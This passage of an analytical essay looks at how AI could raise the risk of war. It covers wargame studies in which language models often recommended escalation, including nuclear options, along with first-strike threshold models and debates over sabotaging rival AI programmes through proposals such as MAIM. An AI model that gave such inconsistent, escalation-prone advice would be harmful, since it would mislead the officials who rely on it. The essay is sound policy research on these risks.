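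The advice was often inconsistent, though. Jensen and colleagues asked each question five times, reordering the options each time, and all five answers agreed on only 43 per cent of the escalation questions. Seven of the eight models recommended nuclear options most often when advising North Korea. A government that relied on one answer might therefore act in a way that neither its rivals nor its own officials could predict.

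In *The Prompt War*, Chupilkin (2025) tested which facts make a model favour war. He asked GPT-4o mini, an older model, to rate 640 versions of a proposed military intervention from 0 to 100, 100 times each. Strong support at home raised the score by about 26 points, and a high chance of victory raised it by about 23. High military or civilian casualties lowered it by much less. In four of the five scenarios the rival was not about to attack another country, so the model was mostly judging whether a war would be popular and winnable.

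### What simulated play can show

The studies of language models do not show how people would behave in the same position. In 2024, Max Lamparth and colleagues compared the two in a simulated crisis between the United States and China without nuclear options. The models could be more aggressive than the national security experts who played the same game, and the models' choices changed with details of the scenario. Testing a model thousands of times measures its behavior precisely, but does not make it a better substitute for a president. War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* argues that researchers need to calibrate AI players before drawing more than anecdotal conclusions.

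Exercises with human players have other limits. RAND's 2020 wargame was a single game, and another group might have ignored the destroyer or left the submarine alone. Players also know that nobody will die, and the designers decide what kind of crisis they face. These studies can reveal a sequence of misunderstandings that planners had not considered, or show that a deadline makes a particular model more aggressive, but researchers cannot use them to estimate how often a real crisis would end in war.

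### Losing machines instead of people

There is also evidence that machines can make a crisis less dangerous. Erik Lin-Greenberg, an American political scientist, ran wargames in which national security professionals lost either a drone or a crewed aircraft to enemy fire. Those who had lost a drone retaliated less. This fits what happened in June 2019, when Iran shot down a large American surveillance drone and President Trump called off a strike in response. He said that killing an estimated 150 people would be out of proportion to the loss of an uncrewed aircraft.

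Drones could raise the overall risk of war even if each incident is less likely to lead to retaliation, because governments may send drones where they would not send crews, and rivals may be more willing to shoot at them. Suppose two rivals would have ten incidents with crewed aircraft, each with a 2 per cent chance of leading to war. The total risk would be about 18 per cent. If drones halved the risk of each incident but tripled the number of incidents, the total would rise to about 26 per cent. RAND's wargame gives an example of how attacks on drones could escalate, in which China's attacks on uncrewed craft led to the sinking of a submarine with people on board.

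What a weapon does may matter more to its victims than whether it uses AI. The Atlantic Council found that the choice of target, the physical damage and the casualties drive escalation. At the study's workshop in Washington, participants considered how to respond to an AI-enabled drone attack in the Baltic region. They preferred diplomacy and electronic warfare, followed by conventional strikes, cyber operations and directed-energy weapons such as lasers. They thought it unacceptable for NATO to disable the drones with the electromagnetic pulse from a nuclear explosion.

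An earlier set of crisis games, reported in CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability*, supports the same conclusion. Researchers randomly varied what players knew about a rival great power's use of AI, and this had no observable effect on the players' strategies.

These findings count against the idea that AI is alarming in itself, but they are less relevant to false signals because participants in the Atlantic Council's workshop knew they were responding to an attack. If an incident's effects are what matter, an accident that kills a ship's crew could be as dangerous as a deliberate attack, at least until the victim learns it was an accident. The Atlantic Council accepts that AI's speed and opacity leave more room for misperception and miscalculation.

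### Would leaders hand over the decision?

AI Frontiers argues that no government is likely to let a machine decide on nuclear war. The machine would have to resist every enemy attempt to feed it false data, which AI developers have found very hard to achieve, and it would have no past nuclear wars to learn from. Political leaders are also too confident in their own judgement to give up the most important decision they could face. In China, only the chairman of the Central Military Commission can order the use of nuclear weapons. A study of more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals from the Chinese military found none for AI that would make nuclear decisions.

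Payne agrees that nobody proposes to let language models make nuclear decisions, which is a good reply to the headlines about Payne's study. But false signals are still dangerous when humans make the decisions. Petrov's computer could not launch anything, yet it falsely reported five incoming missiles. Nazir and Imtiaz note that the promise by Presidents Biden and Xi to keep humans in control covered only the final decision, not the warning and analysis systems that inform leaders.

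The argument is also weaker for conventional forces, where much more junior people decide how far to trust a machine. An admiral can let a ship's defences fire automatically without asking a president, as the allies did in RAND's wargame.

The 2026 war with Iran offers some reassurance about that kind of use. American forces used AI to help strike more than 10,000 targets in the first four weeks, and Iran used AI in its own targeting. According to AI Frontiers, nobody has linked the decision to go to war or the use of AI in it to the fears raised by the simulations. But the two sides were already fighting, so a machine's mistake could not have started the war. Armed rivals still at peace, such as the United States and China, have not yet faced a serious test of this kind.

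## Why fear of attack can make a state strike first

Misjudging a rival or believing a false alarm leads to war only if the frightened government decides that attacking is safer than waiting. Thomas Schelling, an American economist, explained in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) how two sides could both reach that decision even when neither wants to fight. He imagined a householder who goes downstairs at night with a gun and meets an armed burglar. The burglar may prefer to leave quietly, and the householder may prefer to let him. But each may fear that the other will shoot, and each knows that the same fear gives the other a reason to shoot. Schelling called this the reciprocal fear of surprise attack.

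Suppose a government has no plan to attack its rival and is sure that the rival also prefers peace. But it has just held a military exercise, and it thinks there is a 40 per cent chance that the rival has mistaken the exercise for the start of an attack and is about to strike in self-defence. If the government strikes first to protect itself, it launches the attack that the rival feared.

### The belief at which a state strikes

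Whether a 40 per cent chance is enough depends on how the state values four outcomes. Let b be its payoff if both sides wait, f if it strikes first, s if the rival strikes first, and m if both strike at once. Let p be the state's estimate of the chance that the rival is about to attack. Its two choices are then worth:

Waiting: (1 − p)b + ps

Striking: (1 − p)f + pm

Striking is better when p(m − s) is greater than (1 − p)(b − f), which rearranges to:

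p > (b − f) / [(b − f) + (m − s)]

The state loses b − f if it attacks a rival that would have left it alone, and saves m − s if it attacks a rival that was about to attack anyway.

Suppose b is 0, f is −20, s is −100 and m is −60. The threshold is then 20/(20 + 40), or one third. This state prefers peace even to a successful first strike, but it should still attack if it thinks the chance that its rival will attack is more than one in three. The state whose suspicion rose from 30 to 53 per cent when its rival's submarines dispersed without explanation would have passed that threshold after a single ambiguous move.

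Suppose new technology widens the first-strike advantage, so that f improves to −10 and s worsens to −110. The threshold falls to 10/(10 + 50), or one sixth, so a suspicion of 20 per cent is enough to make the state strike first. If the rival has the same technology, its threshold has fallen too. The first state then has more reason to expect an attack, even though neither state's intentions have changed.

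The formula allows only two choices, but real governments can also move their aircraft, put crews on alert or call the rival. Precautions that would limit the damage from an attack raise s, which makes waiting safer. If s rises from −100 to −70 in the first example, the threshold doubles to two thirds.

Rivals can also bargain. Suppose two states dispute territory worth 100, a war would cost each of them 20, and each has an even chance of winning. Fighting is then worth 30 to each, so each should accept any division that gives it at least 30. If whoever strikes first has a 60 per cent chance of winning, each will want at least 40, which leaves fewer acceptable deals. If that chance is 75 per cent, each will want at least 55, and no division can satisfy both. The online lesson *Preemptive War*, from Game Theory 101, concludes that preemptive wars should be uncommon because a first-strike advantage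 rarely outweighs the costs of fighting. Smaller advantages still reduce the number of possible deals, which can contribute to wars of other kinds.

### When more weapons deter and when they provoke

Chassang and Padró i Miquel (2008) turned Schelling's idea into a formal model in *Conflict and Deterrence under Strategic Risk*. They first suppose that both states know exactly what peace is worth. Peace can then last as long as neither state would gain by attacking a peaceful rival. In the notation above, this means that b, which here includes the value of peace in future years, is at least as large as f. How badly a state would fare under a surprise attack doesn't matter, because neither state expects one.

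They then suppose that each state makes its own very accurate but imperfect estimate of what peace is worth. When a government finds peace only just worth keeping, its rival's estimate is about as likely to be lower as higher, and a rival with a lower estimate will attack. The government should therefore put the chance of attack at about one half. Peace between equally armed states thus survives only if the strike threshold is above one half, which means that b − f is larger than m − s. This remains true however small the errors become. The state with a threshold of one third could live in peace with a rival if each were certain of the other's view, but even slight doubt would make both attack.

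In the model, extra weapons on both sides make war worse for everyone, including the state that starts it. This lowers f and discourages aggression. But the weapons may hurt the victim of a surprise attack far more than the attacker, which increases m − s and strengthens the motive to strike first. The invented payoffs below, with b at 0 throughout, show both effects.

| Weapons on both sides | Strikes first (f) | Both strike (m) | Struck first (s) | Threshold |
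|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light | −10 | −20 | −25 | 67% |
| Intermediate | −20 | −60 | −100 | 33% |
| Nuclear | −990 | −995 | −1,000 | 99.5% |

Peace becomes more fragile when both sides move from light to intermediate weapons, but much more stable when they move on to nuclear weapons, because if both would be ruined, it hardly matters who fired first. Chassang and Padró i Miquel offer this as a reason nuclear weapons may have deterred the superpowers while semi-automatic guns seem to fuel civil wars in Africa.

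Unequal strength also reduces one danger while increasing another. A much stronger state has little to fear from a surprise attack, and a much weaker one has little to gain by launching one, so both have less reason to preempt. But the stronger state is more tempted to attack for gain, and the weaker state must keep enough weapons to deter such an attack. If the same reasoning applies to AI, a large lead for one country might reduce the fear of surprise attack but increase the danger of deliberate aggression, while a close contest would do the opposite.

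The model takes each side's arsenal as given and leaves out bargaining. It also assumes that striking first gains little when an arsenal is enormous. For nuclear weapons, that is true only if a surprise attack cannot destroy most of them.

### How AI could widen the advantage

Nuclear powers protect their ability to retaliate, known as a second-strike capability, mainly by keeping some missiles on submarines and mobile trucks, which are hard to find. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, Horowitz reviews how AI could expose these weapons. On land, drones could watch mobile launchers while algorithms combined their images with other intelligence, quickly enough to follow the launchers almost in real time. At sea, a navy could place linked sensors in narrow passages, such as the waters between Greenland, Iceland and the United Kingdom, to detect passing submarines.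 Task Force Ocean, an American naval research programme, set out to collect ocean data and train algorithms to outperform people at tracking.

An attacker might also target the network that carries the order to fire the weapons, rather than the weapons themselves. AI is already making hacking faster. Because some countries run nuclear and conventional forces through the same command systems, an attack meant only to blind an enemy's conventional forces could look like the start of a nuclear strike.

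The third danger is that AI may make conventional war so fast that leaders fear losing before they have time for a reasoned decision about nuclear weapons. They might respond by planning to launch on warning, before enemy missiles land, or by authorising officers in advance to fire without further orders. A similar fear led the Soviet Union to build its Perimeter system, which most accounts describe as passing launch authority to local commanders if it detected a nuclear attack and the General Staff did not respond. Such arrangements make retaliation more certain, but they also make false alarms more dangerous and give a rival that knows about them more to fear in a crisis.

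A first strike can become more tempting even if it would not disarm the enemy completely. Suppose AI helps whoever strikes to destroy part of the other's arsenal, so that in the nuclear row of the table f improves from −990 to −600 and m from −995 to −800. The threshold then falls from 99.5 to 75 per cent. Attacking is still a catastrophe for the attacker, but a government that is 80 per cent sure of being hit would now attack, whereas before it would have waited.

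### Fearon on why retaliation would survive

James Fearon, a political scientist at Stanford, doubts that AI could do even this much for long. In his chapter of the Perry World House and RAND volume, he uses "AGI" to cover everything from today's language models to superintelligence, so his argument also applies to ordinary military AI. To undo the effects of nuclear weapons, a state would need either a reliable disarming strike or a nearly perfect defence. He thinks both are unlikely unless AI could control people's minds.

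A disarming strike has to find and destroy submarines, mobile launchers, airborne bombers and buried stores at the same moment. Thousands of steps must go right, and nobody can rehearse the whole operation. If an attacker had an independent 98 per cent chance of destroying each of 50 hidden weapons, it would destroy all 50 only 36 per cent of the time. Real failures would often share a cause, such as a faulty satellite, so the attacker could not trust even that figure. Better AI would improve simulations of a strike, but there are no past disarming strikes to check them against.

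The defender can also make the attacker's task harder without advanced AI. It can add decoys, or choose its patrol routes at random so that no amount of computing could predict them. Fearon reports a colleague's suggestion that if the oceans became transparent, missile submarines could move to Lake Superior, Lake Baikal or Lake Qinghai, where enemy submarine hunters cannot follow. The defender could also isolate its command systems more strictly from outside networks and use printed tables of random codes. Hackers who disabled a command network anyway would only delay a response, because the missiles would still be there. Missile defence faces similar problems, since an enemy can overwhelm it with decoys or deliver a bomb another way, such as by smuggling.

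Fearon therefore considers a planned first strike unlikely, even by a leader who believes the odds have improved. He sees more danger in reciprocal fear during an intense crisis or at the start of a war, and he proposes making retaliatory forces sturdier.

Fearon's case against a complete disarming strike is convincing, but it is less reassuring about the months or years before a defender has adapted, since new submarines and command systems take far longer to build than new software. He accepts that restoring the balance could create new dangers, and some countermeasures could increase the fear they are meant to relieve. A state that scatters its launchers during a crisis may appear to be preparing an attack. Fearon also mentions that a worried state could hide nuclear weapons inside its rival's territory. These might well survive a first strike, but a government that found one would be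 unlikely to see it as a defensive measure.

The first-strike advantage is already larger in conventional war than in nuclear war. American bases and ships in the western Pacific are vulnerable to Chinese missiles, and Fearon thinks AI-assisted targeting could help China disable them early in an attack on Taiwan. He would protect American missiles there much as nuclear powers protect theirs, by putting them on submarines, mobile launchers and bombers. He also expects AI to help defenders more than attackers, since attackers must cross open ground under more accurate fire. Hacking could also encourage caution, because a commander who suspects the enemy has hacked his systems cannot be sure his attack will work.

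A nuclear first-strike advantage might prevent some conventional wars. *Nuclear Stability and Conventional Conflict* (Trager 2024) models states whose temptation to strike first with nuclear weapons depends on the other side's ability to retaliate. In the model, conventional war becomes much less likely when that temptation exists. A government that might otherwise risk a limited fight over an island has good reason to avoid one that could turn nuclear at once. If AI weakened confidence in retaliation, small wars might become rarer, but any that did break out might be more dangerous.

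### Horowitz on confidence in second-strike forces

Horowitz shares many of Fearon's doubts about tracking. After finding a launcher, an attacker still has to pass its location to a weapon, and the weapon has to reach it. A truck moving at 40 kilometres an hour would be 10 kilometres away after 15 minutes. Underwater drones have little room for batteries and have difficulty communicating through water, and a navy would need an enormous number of sensors to watch even a few passages. Faster detection of missile launches might also give leaders more time to decide whether a warning was real.

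Horowitz's main argument is that a government that doubts its second-strike forces may accept an occasional malfunction in return for a machine that can respond at once. A government that trusts those forces has little reason to take the risks of automating them. He thinks this may help to explain why American officials have been unenthusiastic about AI in nuclear command, while Russia, which considers its conventional forces weaker, has pursued Poseidon, a nuclear-armed underwater drone. North Korea and Pakistan could be even more tempted to automate. Authoritarian rulers might have a second motive, since an officer might disobey an order that a machine would carry out.

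If he is right, the states that most fear a disarming strike will adopt automation first, and they are also the most likely to believe a false alarm. A rival can reduce that danger by not threatening their retaliatory forces, although a navy that has learned to follow enemy submarines will be reluctant to stop.

Horowitz expects the risk to change over time. People often trust new technology too much at first. In experiments by the psychologist Linda Skitka and colleagues, people who had a very reliable but imperfect automated aid did worse at a monitoring task than people who had none. They missed events that the aid failed to report, and followed its advice even when accurate instruments showed it was wrong. Later, after accidents, users may trust a good system too little and ignore it when it correctly identifies a false alarm. Trust comes to match performance only with experience. This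 remains a theory because there is so little evidence from nuclear forces.

### Schneider on belief in an advantage

Fearon's argument concerns what AI could really do, but leaders act on what they think it can do. Jacquelyn Schneider, who runs a wargaming programme at the Hoover Institution, argues in *Neither Pandora's box nor a panacea* that new technologies seldom give anyone a lasting advantage in taking territory. The danger, she argues, is that governments come to believe that they do, or believe that they themselves are so vulnerable that they must attack.

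Schneider's evidence comes from a wargame that put players on the brink of nuclear war, with no clear way to calm the crisis or to win, and gave them a cyber weapon for hacking the enemy's nuclear command network. Many players disregarded a warning in the instructions that nobody knew how much the weapon would disable or for how long. Their faith in it made first strikes on nuclear arsenals more likely. Players who knew little about nuclear strategy were the most willing to use it.

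In the nuclear example above, a government with that kind of faith might put f at −100 and m at −550. With s still at −1,000, it would be willing to strike at a suspicion of just 18 per cent, although its weapons worked no better than before. Karl Mueller, in the volume from Perry World House and RAND, likewise argues that stability depends on what leaders believe about AI. Miles Brundage warns that a state which thinks its deterrent is about to fail may feel it has to strike first.

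Schneider cites early research in which inexperienced users were especially likely to trust AI too much, and she notes that many AI agents present their answers with unwarranted confidence. But her wargame tested a hacking tool and gave players few good alternatives. It is also better evidence about confidence in one's own weapons than about fear of a rival's. The crisis games that CSIS reported are mildly reassuring about that fear, because players did not observably change their strategies when they learned more about a rival's AI.

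### How often states have struck first out of fear

In *Exploding the Powder Keg Myth* (1995), the American political scientist Dan Reiter counted only three of the 67 wars between states from 1816 to 1980 as preemptive: the First World War, China's entry into the Korean War in 1950, and Israel's attack on Egypt in 1967. He found that other motives also mattered in all three.

These cases also differ in how far the attacker misread its enemy. In 1914 Germany's war plan depended on defeating France before Russia was ready, so Russia's mobilisation, which was real, threatened to ruin it. But German generals also wanted to fight before Russia finished rearming, which is a motive for preventive war. In 1950 China sent troops against American-led forces approaching its border. The Truman administration did not intend to invade China, but it had ignored Chinese warnings about advancing into North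 Korea, so China's fear was understandable.

In 1967 Egypt massed troops in the Sinai and closed the Straits of Tiran to Israeli shipping. Historians still disagree about whether President Nasser meant to attack. Menachem Begin, who had joined Israel's cabinet days before the war, said in 1982 that the Egyptian deployments did not prove that Nasser meant to. Striking first gave Israel a large advantage, since it destroyed most of Egypt's air force on the ground within hours.

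Reiter argues that such wars are rare mainly for political reasons. A state that attacks first looks like the aggressor and may lose allies, foreign aid and support at home. Israel held back in October 1973 for such reasons. These risks make f worse, so a government needs a stronger suspicion before it attacks. Moral objections can also discourage a first strike. *Historical Trends on Preemption*, a paper released by the Pentagon, suggests that American aversion to starting wars was probably the main reason the United States did not exploit its nuclear monopoly after 1945.

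Lindley's higher count in *The Practice of Pre-emptive and Preventive Wars* (2006) is compatible with Reiter's because it combines preemptive and preventive wars, and many of them may have been preventive. Lindley examined 79 wars between 1816 and 1997 and classed 19 to 33 per cent as one or the other, with 29 per cent as his best estimate. He counted wars in which a state content with the existing order attacked one that wanted to change it. His data did not show whether the attacker thought a threat was imminent, so he could not separate the two kinds.

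Lindley's data are also relevant to Schneider's worry. He and a colleague found that states won 73 per cent of the wars they started in the nineteenth century but only 33 per cent of those they started after 1945. He takes this as a sign that governments now misjudge their chances more often, although a government can also lose a war it knew was risky.

Reiter's count cannot show how often a frightened government nearly attacked but then waited. It also covers a period in which few states could hope to cripple an enemy in the first hour. The political damage he describes depends on everyone knowing who attacked. A state that hacked and disabled its rival's command network might escape blame for a while, but not after it launched missiles.

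## Attacking a rival's AI programme before it succeeds

A government can also attack a rival whose intentions it understands. If the rival is growing stronger and could dictate terms in five years, the government may prefer to fight now, even though it doesn't expect the rival to attack.

### The commitment problem

War harms both sides, so a declining state and a rising one should be able to find a bargain they both prefer to fighting. James Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) explains why they might fail. The rising state can promise not to exploit its future strength, but nothing will make it keep that promise once it is strong. Political scientists call this a commitment problem.

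Suppose two states, one of them declining, dispute a territory that yields 100 now and another 100 later. Each would lose 20 by going to war, and the winner would keep the territory from then on. The declining state has a 70 per cent chance of winning today, so fighting now is worth 0.7 × 200 − 20 = 120. Later its chance will drop to 10 per cent. Fighting then would be worth 0.1 × 100 − 20 = −10, which is worse than giving in, so its rival will be able to take everything. Even if the rival hands over all of today's yield, the declining state gets only 100 from peace.

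War today is worth 40 to the rising state, so both states would do better than war if the declining state received 140 over the two periods and the rising state received 60. But the rising state would have to hand over at least 40 of the 140 later, when it could refuse without fear of the consequences.

A slower decline would remove the problem. If the declining state still had a 50 per cent chance of winning a later war, that war would be worth 30 to it, so its rival would have to leave it at least that much. Peace could then be worth 130 in total, compared with 120 from war. Robert Powell generalised this result in *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006). Bargaining fails when power shifts so far and so fast that the change outweighs what the two sides would save by avoiding war.

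States therefore have only a weak motive to start a preventive war over better targeting software that armies adopt over ten years. They would have a much stronger motive to start one over an AI that transformed a rival's power within months.

### Iraq and the programme that did not exist

The rising state in the example above grows stronger whatever it does, but a government chooses whether to start a weapons programme. Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro model that choice in *Known Unknowns* (2014). In their model, if a rival could see the programme and would attack to stop it, starting it would be pointless, so the two states should stay at peace.

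If a state never attacked without proof, its rival could arm in secret at little risk, but if it always attacked on suspicion, the rival would gain nothing by staying unarmed. In the model, states therefore sometimes arm in secret, and their rivals sometimes attack on suspicion alone. Some of those attacks fall on a state that has no programme. The attacker is wrong about the facts, but its decision is reasonable given what it could see, provided that the feared weapon would shift power a great deal and the losses from war look small by comparison.

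Debs and Monteiro use the 2003 invasion of Iraq as their main example. The Bush administration thought a nuclear-armed Iraq would be far harder to contain, and it expected a short war. It could not rule out a nuclear programme because Saddam Hussein had obstructed inspectors. After the invasion, American investigators found no stockpiles of banned weapons and concluded that Iraq had ended its nuclear programme in 1991.

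The Iraq war fits the model imperfectly. Inspectors had returned to Iraq in November 2002, had found no sign of a revived nuclear programme, and were asking for more time. If uncertainty about Iraq's weapons had been the government's only concern, it would have had good reason to let them continue. Many historians think that the administration wanted to remove Saddam Hussein anyway, in which case doubt about his weapons served to justify the war more than to cause it.

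### How beliefs can reverse the decision

A rough test shows what a government would have to believe before it attacked an AI programme. It is only an illustration, with invented numbers. Attacking pays when:

(chance that the programme yields a decisive advantage) × (chance that an attack stops it) × (loss if the programme succeeds) > cost of attacking

Two governments might look at photographs of the same data centres and reach opposite decisions about whether to attack. Suppose each would lose 100 if the rival gained a decisive advantage and 15 by attacking. One government thinks that the programme has a 20 per cent chance of yielding that advantage and that an attack has a 30 per cent chance of stopping it. It expects an attack to reduce its losses by 0.2 × 0.3 × 100 = 6, which is less than 15, so it should hold back. The other puts the same chances at 80 and 70 per cent, which raises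 the expected reduction to 56, so it should attack.

| Expected saving from an attack | 30% chance that it works | 70% chance that it works |
|---|---|---|
| 20% chance of a decisive advantage | 6 | 14 |
| 80% chance of a decisive advantage | 24 | 56 |

Greater faith in AI is enough to change the first government's decision, since 24 exceeds the cost of 15, but greater faith in its own bombers or hackers is not quite enough.

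The test also shows how a state with no secret programme could be attacked. Suppose the more worried government thinks there is only a 30 per cent chance that a secret programme exists. Its expected saving falls from 56 to 16.8, but that is still more than 15, so it would attack even though it believed its rival probably had no such programme.

Nuclear weapons make an attack less attractive. If attacking carried a 5 per cent chance of a nuclear war, and that war counted as a loss of 1,000, the expected loss from attacking would rise from 15 to 65 and even the more worried government should wait. But a leader who feared defeat in the AI race as much as nuclear war would also put the loss from defeat at 1,000, and the attack would look worthwhile again.

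### Burdette and Demelash on AGI

Burdette and Demelash (2025), in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, asked whether the development of AGI could tempt states into war. They took no position on when AGI might arrive. In the three scenarios they examined, they judged the probability of war to be low in absolute terms. They thought a state was more likely to start a preventive war to preserve its monopoly on AGI than to prevent a rival from gaining one.

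Their revised version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, keeps both findings but makes the comparison about preventive attacks instead of preventive war. The change matters because a single raid on a data centre might not lead to a war.

Clark (2025), in *Import AI 430*, a newsletter about AI research, quotes the four variables that Burdette and Demelash used: the kind of power shift leaders expect, how well preventive measures would work, what drawbacks those measures would have, and whether leaders think conflict with the rival is inevitable. The danger of a preventive attack is greatest if leaders expect AGI to bring explosive economic growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they also think the change will be quick and the first country to get there will keep its lead. If AI spreads slowly through armies and economies, a country that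 falls behind has time to catch up and less reason to attack.

Misread intentions can still cause trouble through the fourth variable. A rival's growing strength is alarming only if the rival might use it to attack or to make extreme demands. Britain let the United States overtake it in the early twentieth century without a war, partly because British leaders had stopped treating the Americans as a likely enemy. A government that wrongly believes its rival is bent on domination will see a commitment problem, even if a less suspicious government would see only a competitor. But even a government that reads its rival's current leaders correctly can infer little about what their successors will want.

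The other three variables help explain why a state might fight harder to keep a monopoly than to prevent one. A government that already has AGI knows what the technology can do, while one trying to stop a rival's first AGI has to act on a forecast. AGI might also give its owner better tools for sabotage and better defences against retaliation, so an attack would look more effective and less risky. A state that is behind lacks these tools and defences and would be attacking a rival that may soon be much stronger.

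If Burdette and Demelash are right, the winner of the race is the state to worry about most. But in a strategy game described in Axios' *Seeing the future of AI — through a board game* (2025), governments that see themselves falling behind sometimes turn to military action to stop the leader from deploying a radically transformative AI. The game's developers say this concern has grown over time. Both findings can be right, because Burdette and Demelash compare the likelihood of two motives and dismiss neither. The game also compresses years of rivalry into an afternoon, which makes the shift in power feel more sudden than it might be in reality.

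### Who believes in a decisive advantage?

*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes another RAND exercise, in which participants recommended how the US government should respond to the development of an AGI. Those who thought AGI would give a first-mover advantage wanted a more aggressive response, which would have meant bypassing the government's usual procedures.

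Clark points out that government advisers who explain how powerful AI may become could make leaders readier to attack, but leaving leaders ignorant seems reckless too. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) uses the same point to argue against the United States racing to build superintelligence. The usual case for racing assumes that superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage and that states put their survival first. If both assumptions are true, other states have a strong reason to stop the United States before it succeeds.

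It is uncertain whether China's leaders hold those beliefs. IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* expects China to follow American AI closely, and doubts that American companies could keep their technical progress secret from Chinese spies. It notes, however, that influential people in China are more sceptical than their American counterparts that today's language models will lead to superintelligence. A sceptical government has less reason to attack, but if the sceptics were wrong, China might realise this so late that it had little time to consider alternatives to force.

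### Mutual assured AI malfunction

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argue that the threat of sabotage could keep the peace by deterring any bid for AI dominance. They call this mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction.

The 2025 paper "Superintelligence Strategy" argues that a rival's AI project threatens other states whether it goes well or badly. If the rival loses control of its AI, everyone is in danger, and if it keeps control, it may be able to dominate everyone else. Other states therefore don't need to predict which will happen before they sabotage the project. They could begin by hacking in to quietly spoil a training run and, if that failed, escalate to physical attacks on data centres.

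MAIM is partly a prediction. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang expect superpowers to behave this way whether or not anyone adopts it as a policy, and they want governments to prepare for it. They want states to state in advance how they would escalate, to distinguish threatening projects from ordinary uses of AI, and to build large data centres far from cities so that an attack would kill fewer people. Telling a rival what would provoke an attack could prevent some of the misunderstandings that start wars.

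One of their own scenarios shows how the arrangement could go wrong. The United States starts a national project to build superintelligence and pulls ahead of China without being sabotaged. The project produces neither superintelligence nor a new superweapon, so the balance of power barely changes, but Beijing still treats the attempt as a severe escalation.

Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, three RAND researchers, raised objections within days in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (2025). Mazarr restates the main ones in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*. Neither the United States nor China could hit the hundreds of AI sites in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons, so the threat isn't credible. There is no obvious threshold at which a project would warrant an attack, and intelligence about a rival's progress is unlikely to be good enough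 to justify a war. A country that reached superintelligence before anyone attacked could use it to block an attack, which would reward it for rushing.

Mazarr worries most that each side would scrutinise the other "with an intensity verging on paranoia". He also thinks that MAIM reverses the logic of Cold War deterrence. The threat of mutual destruction kept the peace because neither superpower could gain by striking first, whereas MAIM requires both sides to stay ready to do so.

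Hendrycks has answered critics of the proposal in an essay with Adam Khoja. The strongest defence on where to set the threshold is already in *Superintelligence Strategy*. *Superintelligence Strategy* says to watch for a project that attempts an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems carry out AI research and each generation builds a better one. That is more specific than "superintelligence", and a government could name it in advance as the step it would not tolerate. As for whether a threat of sabotage is credible, a saboteur would not have to destroy hundreds of sites if corrupting one critical training run would be enough.

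These answers narrow the disagreement but do not settle it. Rendall and colleagues note that AI coding agents already play a crucial part in AI engineering and that the early stages of such a recursion have arguably begun. If so, the recursion is a matter of degree, and two governments could sincerely disagree about whether it had gone too far. Quiet sabotage may also fail to deter, because a laboratory whose training run fails may blame a software fault and try again. Sabotage obvious enough to serve as a warning, however, is much more likely to provoke retaliation.

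### Making an attack pointless

Other proposals are meant to make AI programmes hard to destroy. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, draw on the Cold War developments that steadied the nuclear rivalry. They want the United States to make its AI industry more resilient and to develop ways of countering the military capabilities that rivals gain from AI. They aim to avoid disaster on the way to AGI, however it arrives, and to leave later leaders as many choices as possible, rather than to win the race or limit its pace.

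Burdette and Demelash give similar advice about the data centres. If AGI depends on enormous computing sites, a country can spread them out, harden them and build spares so that no single site is vital. If these measures cut an attack's chance of success from 70 to 15 per cent in the illustrative test, the more worried government's expected saving drops from 56 to 12. That is less than the 15 it would lose by attacking, so it should no longer attack, even though it fears the programme as much as before.

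Mazarr's alternative to MAIM, Resilient Equilibrium, combines resilience with mutual reassurance. The United States and China would each commit not to attack the other's AI development, while investing enough to avoid falling decisively behind. He expects superintelligence to emerge through many small steps, and in some fields long before others, so that no single moment would give one country absolute power. If he is right, power would shift slowly enough for rivals to adjust, which would remove much of the commitment problem. He accepts that leaders who expected a sudden leap might still act dangerously.

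Advocates of resilience tend to understate its drawbacks. Hardened data centres protect a reckless programme as well as a careful one, so a country that relies on sabotage to stop a rival from losing control of its AI will see them as a provocation. A government that expects its rival to finish hardening its data centres next year may also decide to attack this year. It is therefore safest to harden a programme before anyone believes it is about to succeed.

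Reassurance deals with a different part of the test, the harm that a rival expects if the programme succeeds. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) considers how the United States might convince other countries that it would not use superior AI to trample them, and argues that even a partial increase in their confidence might be enough to prevent a war. The numbers above support this. If the worried government came to believe that there was only a one in four chance that its rival would exploit a decisive advantage, its expected saving from an attack would fall from 56 to 14. But a state that only promises restraint faces the commitment problem again, so it would have to give something up or take a step that is hard to reverse.

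### What attacks on nuclear programmes achieved

No state is publicly known to have bombed a rival's AI programme to stop it from succeeding. Attacks on nuclear programmes are the nearest precedent.

Israel destroyed Iraq's Osirak reactor in an air raid in June 1981. The historian Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer later used Iraqi sources to argue that the raid, which for years had looked like a model of successful prevention, had the opposite effect. Iraq had been drifting towards a weapons capability without a firm plan, and after the raid Saddam Hussein began a larger, secret programme based on enriching uranium. Inspectors discovered its full extent only after the Gulf War of 1991.

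In June 2025 Israel attacked Iran's nuclear sites and killed several of its scientists. The United States then bombed three sites, including an enrichment plant inside a mountain at Fordow. American estimates of how long the attacks delayed Iran's nuclear programme ranged from a few months to about two years. International inspectors could no longer confirm where Iran kept its highly enriched uranium, so the attacks left other countries less certain about the programme than before. By March 2026 the United States and Iran were at war.

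Both attacks suggest that a strike delays a weapons programme without removing the motive for it, and may drive the programme into secrecy. The same would probably be true of a strike on an AI programme. Destroying three quarters of a country's AI chips would stretch a three-month training run to about a year, if the remaining chips could share the work efficiently. Copies of the model would survive, as would the people who know how to build it. That delay could still be valuable to a state close behind in the race, but it would have to expect its rival to become angrier and harder to monitor.

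The United States and China could both retaliate with nuclear weapons, unlike Iraq in 1981 or Iran in 2025. Much less than that can be enough to deter an attack, as an earlier American decision about China shows. In 1963 and 1964 American officials considered destroying China's nuclear sites before its first test and sounded out the Soviet Union about joint action. The Soviet Union was not interested, and President Johnson's advisers decided against attacking alone. China tested its bomb in October 1964, and American leaders came to accept the nuclear-armed China they had greatly feared.

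### Data centres as targets

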